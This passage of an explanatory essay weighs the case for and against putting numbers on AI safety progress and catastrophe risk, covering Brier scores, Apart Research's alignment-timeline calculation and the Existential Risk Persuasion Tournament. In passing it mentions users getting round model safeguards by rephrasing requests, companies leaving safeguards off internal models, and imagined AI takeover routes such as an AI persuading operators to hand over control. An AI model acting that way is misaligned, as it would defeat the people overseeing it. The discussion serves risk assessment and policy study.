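# Whether to Forecast AI Safety Progress in Numbers While AI Is at an Early Stage

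## What it means to forecast AI safety progress, and what "early" means

AI safety is the research and practice of making artificial intelligence systems behave as intended and showing that they do. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims its developers and users have for it, including in situations nobody foresaw. Governments, funders and researchers have to decide how much to spend on this work, which parts of it to support, and how fast AI development should go in the meantime. Those decisions depend on how quickly the safety work is advancing, and some people want that speed expressed in numbers. Others think any number available today is a guess that people will act on as though it were a measurement.

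Safety progress should be distinguished from capability progress, which is improvement in what AI systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, records some of each. One example of capability progress is that by late 2025 coding agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, could reliably finish some jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. An example of safety progress is that it had become harder to trick a model into producing harmful output, although users still sometimes managed it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. The safety example shows the direction of change but, unlike the capability example, has no unit or rate.

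The lack of a unit for safety progress matters when anyone compares it with AI development. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Judging whether they are catching up requires comparing the speed of safety progress with that of AI development, and only the second has even a passable measure. Someone could also forecast technical safety progress perfectly and still misjudge how safe the systems in use are, because companies may not use the safeguards they have. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that AI companies have often left safeguards off the models they run internally.

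### Four kinds of forecast

People who say they are forecasting AI safety may be estimating quite different things.

A date forecast is an estimate of when researchers will reach a safety goal. *Safety timelines*, a 2022 post from the group Apart Research, took 2037 as the median date for a solution to alignment. *AI safety and timelines*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports a gloomier view among the platform's users, who are not hopeful of a solution in time. Such forecasts are hard to check because the dates are distant and there is no agreed test for "solved". The Apart Research post suggested asking 15 recognised experts whether a proposed solution would make advanced AI increase human flourishing, and counting the problem as solved if their average confidence passed 75, 85 or 95%. The experts' answers would themselves be forecasts. A date forecast for a near and well-defined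 goal, such as the first time a model passes a particular safety test, does not have these problems.

An indicator forecast is an estimate of the value a defined safety measure will have on a given date. For example, suppose researchers keep a fixed set of 1,000 attack prompts and measure the share that draws harmful output from the leading models. "On 31 December 2027 the share will be 4%" is an indicator forecast. Anyone can check it on that date if researchers still run the test and have not changed it. A low share may not mean that the models are safe.

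A risk probability is an estimate of the chance of a harmful outcome. People in the field call it p(doom) when the outcome is human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives a prominent recent estimate. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and as easily as they can. He hopes for much better odds because he does not expect them to take quite that path. The condition makes the forecast nearly impossible to check, because it can't be tested if developers do anything slower. Even without a condition, a few years without a takeover would be compatible with a risk of either 10% or 50%, and after a takeover there might be nobody able to check the forecast.

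An effect estimate is an estimate of how much a project or policy would reduce a risk. A funder might estimate that a research grant lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.9% (again an invented figure). *Safety timelines* comes close to making an effect estimate when it assumes that a solution to alignment, once found, would have a 90% chance of leading to human flourishing. To check an effect estimate directly, we would need to see the same world without the project. Experiments can show smaller effects, such as a new monitoring tool catching more misbehaviour in trials than the old one, but whether and by how much that lowers the chance of catastrophe remains a matter of judgement.

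People can check indicator forecasts and some near-term date forecasts within a few years. They will have to wait longest for evidence to correct estimates of p(doom) and the date of a solution, which attract the most attention.

### Probabilities, intervals and scores

An insurer who gives a driver a 3% chance of an accident can base that number on thousands of similar drivers. Christiano says there is no such reference class for an AI takeover, and no quantitative model, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. Philosophers and statisticians call such a number a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief. It still has a definite meaning. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance should be indifferent between a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens and one that pays £100 if a red ball is drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls, 30 of them red. Subjective probabilities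 also have to obey the rules of probability, so a person who gives AI-caused extinction a 10% chance cannot consistently give AI-caused catastrophe of any kind, including extinction, a 5% chance.

For quantities rather than events, forecasters give a credible interval, a range they believe contains the true value with a stated probability. For example, "I am 80% sure that the share of successful attacks will be between 2% and 9%" expresses an 80% credible interval. A wider interval expresses more uncertainty, and one that is too wide is no use to the person making the decision.

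Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and about 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value. Checking this takes many forecasts, so others can't tell whether one person's single p(doom) is well calibrated. Even a well-calibrated forecaster can be unhelpful. Someone who forecasts a town's average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

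The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards calibration and informativeness together. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Three invented forecasts show the arithmetic:

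| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of successful attacks falls below 5% by year's end | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Another laboratory reproduces a published safety result | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A given government makes a certain safety test compulsory | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so a forecast of 0.95 for the replication that failed would have raised its squared gap to about 0.90 and the overall score to about 0.32, which is worse than forecasting 50% throughout.

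The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is smallest when p equals q.

Scoring does little to test forecasts of extinction. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. If extinction does not happen, the midpoint of his older estimate would score about 0.20 and that of the newer one about 0.004, where lower is better. If it does happen, nobody will be left to score them, so the newer estimate will get the better score whenever scoring is possible, whichever was better founded.

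### Three senses of "early"

People who say it is too early for numbers may mean that the dangerous events are a long way off (early in time), that today's systems are still much weaker than the ones that would be dangerous (early in capability), or that researchers lack tested theories, agreed measures and a record of what works (early in the science of safety). It can be early in one sense but not in another, as it was by late 2026, though people often fail to separate the three when they argue.

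It has become hard to defend calling AI capabilities "early". *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists things that AI systems have already done, at considerable expense: generating hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, moving a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and finding and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. On 20 November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a capability update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Someone who worries only about systems that outthink whole organisations can still call this stage early, but it is late for anyone concerned about AI that breaks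 into computers or speeds up AI research.

How much AI has sped up its own development is less certain. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that their scores on an index of benchmarks had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval comes from the benchmark data. METR itself thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and very tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot settle the question because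 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI's researchers used a similar metric on their own models and found only a small increase in pace.

Because of that uncertainty, whether 2026 is early in time is itself a disputed forecast. For illustration, if a dangerous level of capability is ten years away at the old pace, it is 7.7 years away at 1.3 times that pace and 3.3 years away at 3 times, assuming the new pace stays constant. Christiano sees a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful one within six to twelve months. Mother Jones describes warnings of disaster within months as an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years, and notes that many of their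 premises remain hotly contested. Genewein and colleagues accept that human-level AI may come within the decade, but also that progress under current methods may reach its limits by 2030.

The word "early" still fits the science of safety. Bengio and colleagues write that the inner workings of AI models remain poorly understood, that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. They call this last problem the "evaluation gap", and it affects the second part of safety progress, the ability to show that a system behaves as intended. For example, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but even with extensive private data, they could say only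 that it was plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Not everyone accepts that the field is so immature. Transformer's article describes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso leaving his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. Dalrymple says his lower estimate holds even if alignment research makes no further progress. The article disputes this optimism, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic largely does too. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he judges most current models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Christiano calls the available fixes "promising but partial". His coin flip and Dalrymple's 5–8% measure different things, since one concerns takeover on the fastest path and the other extinction, but such a large gap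 would still be surprising in a field with settled methods. Good behaviour in current models is evidence for optimism, but the field has no accepted way to tell how far that behaviour extends to stronger models.

### Acting on thin evidence, or waiting

If AI systems are already powerful while the science of their safety is young, policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts too soon may entrench measures that do not work, such as a mandatory safety test that turns out to predict very little, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

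The historian of science David Collingridge had described a similar bind for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) presents his argument, nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, and by the time people discover the unwelcome ones, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and society that they can hardly control it. Collingridge summarized the early stage in a line quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, restates the problem as a tension between knowledge and control, because the effects become visible only through deployment and growth, which also make the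 technology hard to change.

General-purpose AI has already become somewhat harder to control. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, and note that developers who publicly release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. Forecasting is an attempt to get some of the knowledge while control is still easy. Bengio and colleagues included forecasts of capabilities, made with the Forecasting Research Institute, and scenarios developed with the OECD.

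Opinion divides roughly three ways on whether to forecast safety progress in numbers this early. Supporters say that everyone who funds or regulates safety work already relies on guesses about how it is going, and that writing those guesses down as numbers lets other people test and correct them. Opponents say the risks are still so poorly understood that a number carries more authority than its evidence can support. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* expresses this suspicion about "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. A third group would still use quantities but, rather than a single figure, would plan with ranges, scenarios and thresholds that trigger action.

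## The case for estimating early

### Forecasts that decisions already contain

A company that sells an AI model is acting as if the chance of disaster is acceptably small, even if nobody there has tried to estimate it. A foundation that funds malaria nets instead of alignment research is acting as if the research would do less good per pound. Supporters of early estimates say that both have already made a forecast and can only choose whether to state it where others can criticize it.

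We can sometimes work out the estimate that a decision implies. Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost £1 billion, and that a government counts the catastrophe it fears as a loss of £1 trillion (both figures are invented). The delay is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than £1 billion ÷ £1 trillion, which is 0.1 percentage points. A government that allows the release is acting as if the delay would lower the chance by less than that. If its officials think the delay would lower it by one percentage point, they have made a mistake by their own standards, and they might never notice without doing the division.

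The decision shows only whether the government's forecast is above or below 0.1 points, and only if the officials were weighing costs against expected harm. There are other ways to decide. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, vmasrani recommends that people propose several courses of action, criticize each as hard as they can, and choose the one that best survives. Someone using this method might reject a release because the developer could not shut the model down, without estimating how likely it was that anyone would need to. The method works well when a proposal has a fatal flaw. It is less help to a funder with five decent projects and money for two, because every project has flaws and the funder has to judge how much each is likely to matter. vmasrani's advice in that case is to keep criticizing until one option is left, but a funder may have to decide before then.

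Rough numbers also let people do arithmetic, which can be much more accurate than intuition. In a well-known problem, 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. Most doctors guess that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer. The right answer is 7.8%, because there are so many more healthy women to flag. Suppose a doctor has forgotten how common the disease is and guesses 3%, three times the true rate. The same calculation then gives about 20%, which is still far too high but much closer to the right answer than the intuitive guess of 80%.

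The doctor in this example knew how accurate the test was and how to combine the figures, but people estimating the risk from AI often know neither. The example is a good argument for putting rough inputs into a sound model, but a weaker one for using rough numbers when nobody has such a model.

### What words leave out

The blogger Scott Alexander defends percentages for one-off events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts reporting that people are "very unlikely" to reach Mars by 2050. The same phrase would fit a trip to Pluto, or to the Andromeda galaxy, which would need new physics. Percentages let the team distinguish these cases without inventing and defining finer phrases. A space agency might plan quite differently for a 5% chance than for a 25% chance, but "unlikely" covers both. People also disagree about what such words mean.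 Richards Heuer's 1999 book on intelligence analysis describes an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to common phrases, and their answers differed widely.

AI companies mostly state their overall judgements of catastrophic risk in words. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, automating research and development. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate and would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Readers of the two documents can't tell whether, by "very low", one organisation meant one in a thousand and the other one in a million, or how much the later evidence changed METR's judgement.

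Words cause more trouble when an argument has several steps. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report divides the risk from misaligned models into types and treats each as the product of the chance that the problem exists, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The company then rates these in words. It calls undetected severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would deal with the resulting harm. Readers can't multiply these phrases without choosing numbers for them, and reasonable choices give very different results. Reading them as 1% and 60% gives a 0.4% chance of harm getting through, while reading them as 5% and 50% gives 2.5%, about six times as high.

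In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi goes through the claims behind Anthropic's risk rating one by one. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low" instead of "very low" because it had become less certain. thezvi agrees that uncertainty alone rules out anything below "low", but disputes several of the underlying claims, including that the company's list of threats is good enough to rely on. It would be useful to know whether those objections double the risk or multiply it by fifty, but the labels are too coarse to show the difference.

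Putting numbers on claims can also show that two people are talking about different things. In its risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic claimed to have an achievable path to keeping risks low. One critic disagreed, using "achievable" to mean more than 10% likely to work and "low" to mean a total existential risk from the company of less than 2%. Anthropic replied that it had been referring only to the alignment failures it had already found in that model, and it rewrote the sentence. The numbers made it clear that the critic was asking about everything the company would go on to build, though they did not settle who was right about that larger risk.

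Breaking an estimate into parts can show where a disagreement lies. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 20%. They might both think there is a 50% chance that someone will build a system powerful enough to cause one. Then they differ only about the chance of losing control of such a system, which the first person must put at 2% and the second at 40%. Evidence about how well control methods work might bring their estimates closer, but more evidence about how fast AI is advancing won't.

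Contradictions in people's beliefs can also be easier to notice when the beliefs are stated in numbers. Someone might give AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance, give a crippling AI-run cyberattack a 10% chance, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 5%. These can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone implies a 0.5% chance of catastrophe (10% of 5%), which is five times their overall estimate. The same person could say in words that catastrophe is very unlikely, that an attack is possible, and that an attack would be worrying, and all of it would sound sensible.

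### Checking the forecasters

If a stated number is wrong, other people can point to the error. In one small example, METR found in its review that Anthropic's summary of a survey on how its staff used the model had counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers could catch this error because the company had reported a count, whereas they could only argue with a description such as "very low".

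Stated forecasts also leave a record of how opinion changed. On Metaculus, users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January, and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspapers carried confident articles on both sides during the same weeks, and a reader would have struggled to combine them. Some critics of p(doom) complain that the estimates would be different if someone collected them again today. Supporters reply that an estimate should change when the evidence does, and that tracking those changes is part of the purpose. The reply is fair if evidence causes the changes, which was easier to see when troops were gathering on a border than it is with AI.

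*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff* predicted that AI would make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it did the same for most areas of safety research. In response, a reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines. To agree on a bet, the two sides would have to define a tenfold speed-up and choose who decides whether it has happened. A general discussion of "fast progress" can leave both questions open.

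Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* objects that subjective probabilities have no necessary connection with reality. The theory requires only that a person's beliefs are consistent with one another, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 90% and someone who puts it at 1% can both satisfy it. That is true, but consistency is only a minimum requirement, and Alexander also judges probabilities by whether people who use them do better. If Samotsvety, a group of highly rated forecasters, gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who relies on the figure will do better over many such decisions than one who picks a number at random, because the group has a good forecasting record.

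An oil trader who estimates the chance that the president will be impeached soon finds out what happened. Nobody can build up a record on human extinction, so supporters of early estimates suggest judging people by their shorter-term forecasts. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how quickly AI improves, we have reason to distrust their view of where it is heading. But predicting next year's test scores takes different knowledge from predicting whether developers will keep control of a much stronger system, so a good record on test scores is modest evidence of skill at predicting control.

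Perhaps the most common complaint is that people know too little about AI to give a number. Alexander replies that a probability does not describe how much anyone knows. If one coin is fair and another is biased in a direction you don't know, the right estimate of the chance of heads is 50% for both, even though you know far more about the first. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an estimate can ask. Alexander accepts that people should treat their estimates about AI as more tentative than a weather forecast, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to express a tentative opinion.

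People often repeat a number without asking what it is based on. This happened with one of the few attempts to forecast AI safety progress.

### Apart Research's calculation

In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to talk about AI safety. They marked on a whiteboard when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. When they tried to do the same for a solution to alignment, they found that very few of them had ever thought about it. Apart Research took its median date of 2037 from the few who answered, then asked how likely it was that alignment would be solved before AGI.

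Apart modeled the date when alignment would be solved as a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years. This puts about two-thirds of the probability between 2027 and 2047, and about 7% before the summer of 2022, when alignment was plainly unsolved. *Safety timelines* explains in a footnote that the curve is only for illustration. Apart then drew random dates from this curve and from a Metaculus forecast of AGI, and the solution came first 58.73% of the time.

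It is hard to see how Apart got this figure from the forecast named in its formula, Metaculus's forecast for "weak AGI". According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, that forecast is about a single system that can do things a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the mathematics section of a university entrance exam, and can also explore all the rooms of a difficult video game. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, records that on 31 October 2022 the median date on Metaculus was 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for a stronger version.

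A median AGI date of 2028 can hardly produce the published figure of 58.73%. AGI would then have a 50% chance of arriving by some point in 2028, when Apart's curve gives at most about a 20% chance that alignment is already solved. Even if alignment were certain to be solved first whenever AGI arrived later than that, the total would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100%, or about 60%. To get close to that, AGI would have to arrive either in 2028 or many decades later, with almost no chance of anything in between. A median of 2040 can easily produce the published figure, and a bell curve around 2040 with a standard deviation of 9.2 years reproduces it exactly.

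Apart therefore probably used the stronger question, or an old copy of the weak one, whose median was once as late as 2042. Metaculus's forecasts change constantly, so nobody can confirm this without the curve that Apart sampled. Even with the curve, the last digits would mean little, because it would take about 100 million draws to reduce the random sampling error to half a unit in the second decimal place.

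The choice of question matters because it decides which side of 50% the answer falls on. If both curves are roughly symmetrical, and one date tells us nothing about the other, the solution is more likely than not to come first only if the median date for AGI is later than 2037. For two normal distributions the exact formula is:

P(solution first) = Φ((μA − μS) / √(σA² + σS² − 2ρσAσS))

μA and μS are the middle dates for AGI and for the solution, and σA and σS are their standard deviations. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two dates tend to be early or late together, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The table below is illustrative and does not come from Apart. It keeps the solution's middle date at 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and uses a standard deviation of 12 years for AGI.

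| Middle date for AGI | Correlation −0.5 | No correlation | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 32% | 28% | 11% |
| 2030 | 36% | 33% | 17% |
| 2037 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 56% | 58% | 66% |

Moving the AGI date from 2040 to 2030 lowers the uncorrelated result from 58% to 33%. Forecasts of AGI were shifting by nearly that much. In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that the forecast for the stronger AGI question had moved up to about 2033. With that date the formula gives 40%, so the odds would have gone from favourable to unfavourable in less than five months without any news about alignment.

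Using other forecasters' dates would have moved the result in the opposite direction. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, the median date for a similar kind of advanced AI was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. With standard deviations wide enough to match the uncertainty those groups expressed, the formula gives roughly 65% and 80%. These figures are approximate because the actual forecasts were lopsided, with long tails into the next century.

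The solution date had even weaker support, since it came from a few people at a whiteboard. If we move it to 2050 and leave AGI at 2040, the chance that the solution comes first falls to 26%.

One reader objected that Apart had treated the two dates as independent, which was very unlikely to be true. Better AI can help with alignment research, and a war or a financial crash could delay both kinds of work, so the dates might well move together. They might also move in opposite directions, if a rush towards AGI drew researchers and money away from safety. Apart agreed that there were many such interactions and said the calculation was only meant to show what might be possible once someone had modelled them. The table suggests that the objection was correct but less damaging than it sounds. Correlation changes the size of the lead but can't change which date is more likely to come first, and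 here it matters less than the AGI date.

### From the race to the risk

Apart then estimated how much the chance of a solution should lower p(doom). It began with 28.73%, the average p(doom) of what it described as 24 researchers. For each year AGI might arrive, it took the chance that alignment had been solved by then, multiplied it by the assumed 90% chance that a solution would work, and reduced the risk by that proportion. If AGI arrives in 2037, for example, there is a 50% chance that a solution exists, so the risk falls by 45%, to about 16%. If AGI arrives in 2030, the risk falls only to about 22%.

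Apart's method probably counts the benefit of safety work twice. *Safety timelines* notes in another footnote that many estimates of p(doom) already account for safety work. Someone who says 10% because they expect alignment research to go fairly well has already lowered their estimate, and Apart's method lowers it again.

The average also combines very different estimates, ranging from 0.00002% to 90%. One comes from a survey rather than an individual, and at least five of the contributors are anonymous or use pseudonyms. Some estimates cover the period up to 2070, one is for extinction by 2100, and others have no date. If we take the midpoint wherever an entry gives two figures, the later, corrected version of the list has a mean of about 31% and a median of 10%. Eight entries of 50% or more make up over four-fifths of the sum used to calculate the mean. Almost nobody on the list gave an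 estimate close to the average. Using the median would have cut every result by about two-thirds, for example from 16% to 5.5% for the risk if AGI arrives in 2037.

Some of the entries were also wrong. Apart listed Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, as giving a 30% chance of doom if developers built AGI using "debate", a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. He had given that figure for a specific piece of code in a made-up story that left out the chance to notice and fix problems. For AGI built with debate in general, he thought the number might be about 10%. Another researcher had said that a particular training run had a better than 50% chance of producing an AI that wanted to cause doom, and Apart had recorded this as an overall estimate of 50%. When asked for an overall figure, this researcher said 90%, but admitted to not having thought about it enough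 to hold a strong opinion. Apart corrected both entries.

Apart would have avoided these mistakes if it had followed Alexander's advice to ask what lies behind a number. But the mistakes came to light because Apart had put specific figures next to specific names. If it had written only that many researchers were quite worried, Shah would have had nothing to correct.

The 58.73% is a very poor guide to whether alignment will be solved in time, and a funder who acted on it would in effect be acting on the choice of Metaculus question. The exercise was more useful for finding out what people had not thought about. Fourteen people who cared enough about AI safety to spend a summer day discussing it had opinions about when AGI would arrive but almost none about when the safety work would be finished. Because Apart then wrote down its assumptions, readers could identify the weak ones, and anyone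 can still enter new dates and see how the result changes. A written statement of cautious hope would have rested on the same assumptions, but nobody could have tested it.

The most constructive response came from a reader who proposed replacing the whiteboard guesses with data on how long past research programmes took, choosing programmes that resembled alignment in how theoretical they were and how much funding they had. Apart replied that it was already planning something similar, using the time mathematicians had taken to solve famous problems. *How hard a problem is alignment* also compares the work alignment needs with the work it took to stop steam engines exploding, and concludes that the alignment work will "very likely not" be done in time. Somebody still has to judge how alike the two problems are, but a reader who disagrees can at least look up what happened with steam engines.

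## The case against putting numbers on poorly understood risks

Comparing alignment with steam engines is an attempt to find a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, and that people who put a probability on it are guessing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they concluded that governments should not act on these estimates. They reissued the essay with a new introduction in 2026, when p(doom) estimates were getting more political attention than ever, and judged the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones.

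Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to governments using the probabilities that people now give for extinction from AI, because nobody can show where those numbers come from. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a one-off event a probability, and they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

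Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the answer from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, which is accurate enough to set a premium. Good comparisons are harder to find in international politics. No country had left the eurozone when people began forecasting a Greek exit, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, pointed out that they could still compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge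 whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main things we don't know. They admit that the difference from Greece is one of degree, so their case depends on AI being much less like the events it is compared with than a Greek exit was.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones happen from the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it is about as much as the human brain uses, and then assuming a figure for the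 brain. Even if both assumptions are right, they don't indicate whether people would keep control of AGI.

Plenty of data may not be enough either. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls followed a power law, so the chance of an attack killing more than a given number of people falls in a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Extending that line to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance of terrorists causing extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. The slope also varied over the period, with an exponent anywhere from 1.5 to 3. Over seven orders of magnitude, a difference of 1.5 in the exponent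 would change the answer by a factor of 10^10.5, or about 30 billion. AI has killed far too few people for anyone to draw even the first part of such a line, and the deaths so far involve much weaker systems than the ones people fear.

The remaining option is judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a subjective probability still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining which cases or theory it rests on. Even a forecaster with a good model would have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and no model can provide that probability.

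### The extinction tournament

The best evidence of how much these judgements differ comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 exercise whose AGI dates would have made Apart's result more hopeful. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best-executed attempt to forecast such risks. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts worked through four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded them both for forecasting accurately and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

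| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

An AI expert at the 75th percentile gave a risk estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th. Even among the experts, the upper quartile was 48 times the lower. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the original plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to help the two groups converge on good predictions. In most categories of risk, they did not converge. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

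Narayanan and Kapoor also read the forecasters' reasons. Some forecasters imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or accidentally wiping people out by cooling the planet so that computers run faster. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

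Later estimates are just as scattered. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment had quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists individual estimates as high as the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, put the chance at 10–20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Some of the spread arises because people forecast different outcomes by different dates, but that doesn't explain the spread in the tournament, where everyone answered the same question.

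One group's estimate may be close to the truth even when the groups disagree this much, but a minister reading the table has no good way to tell which one.

### Why the answers vary so much

Someone guessing the population of Tanzania can rule out both a thousand and 20 billion. titotal points out that the probability of extinction has no such limits, so an estimate of it can be off by a factor of a million.

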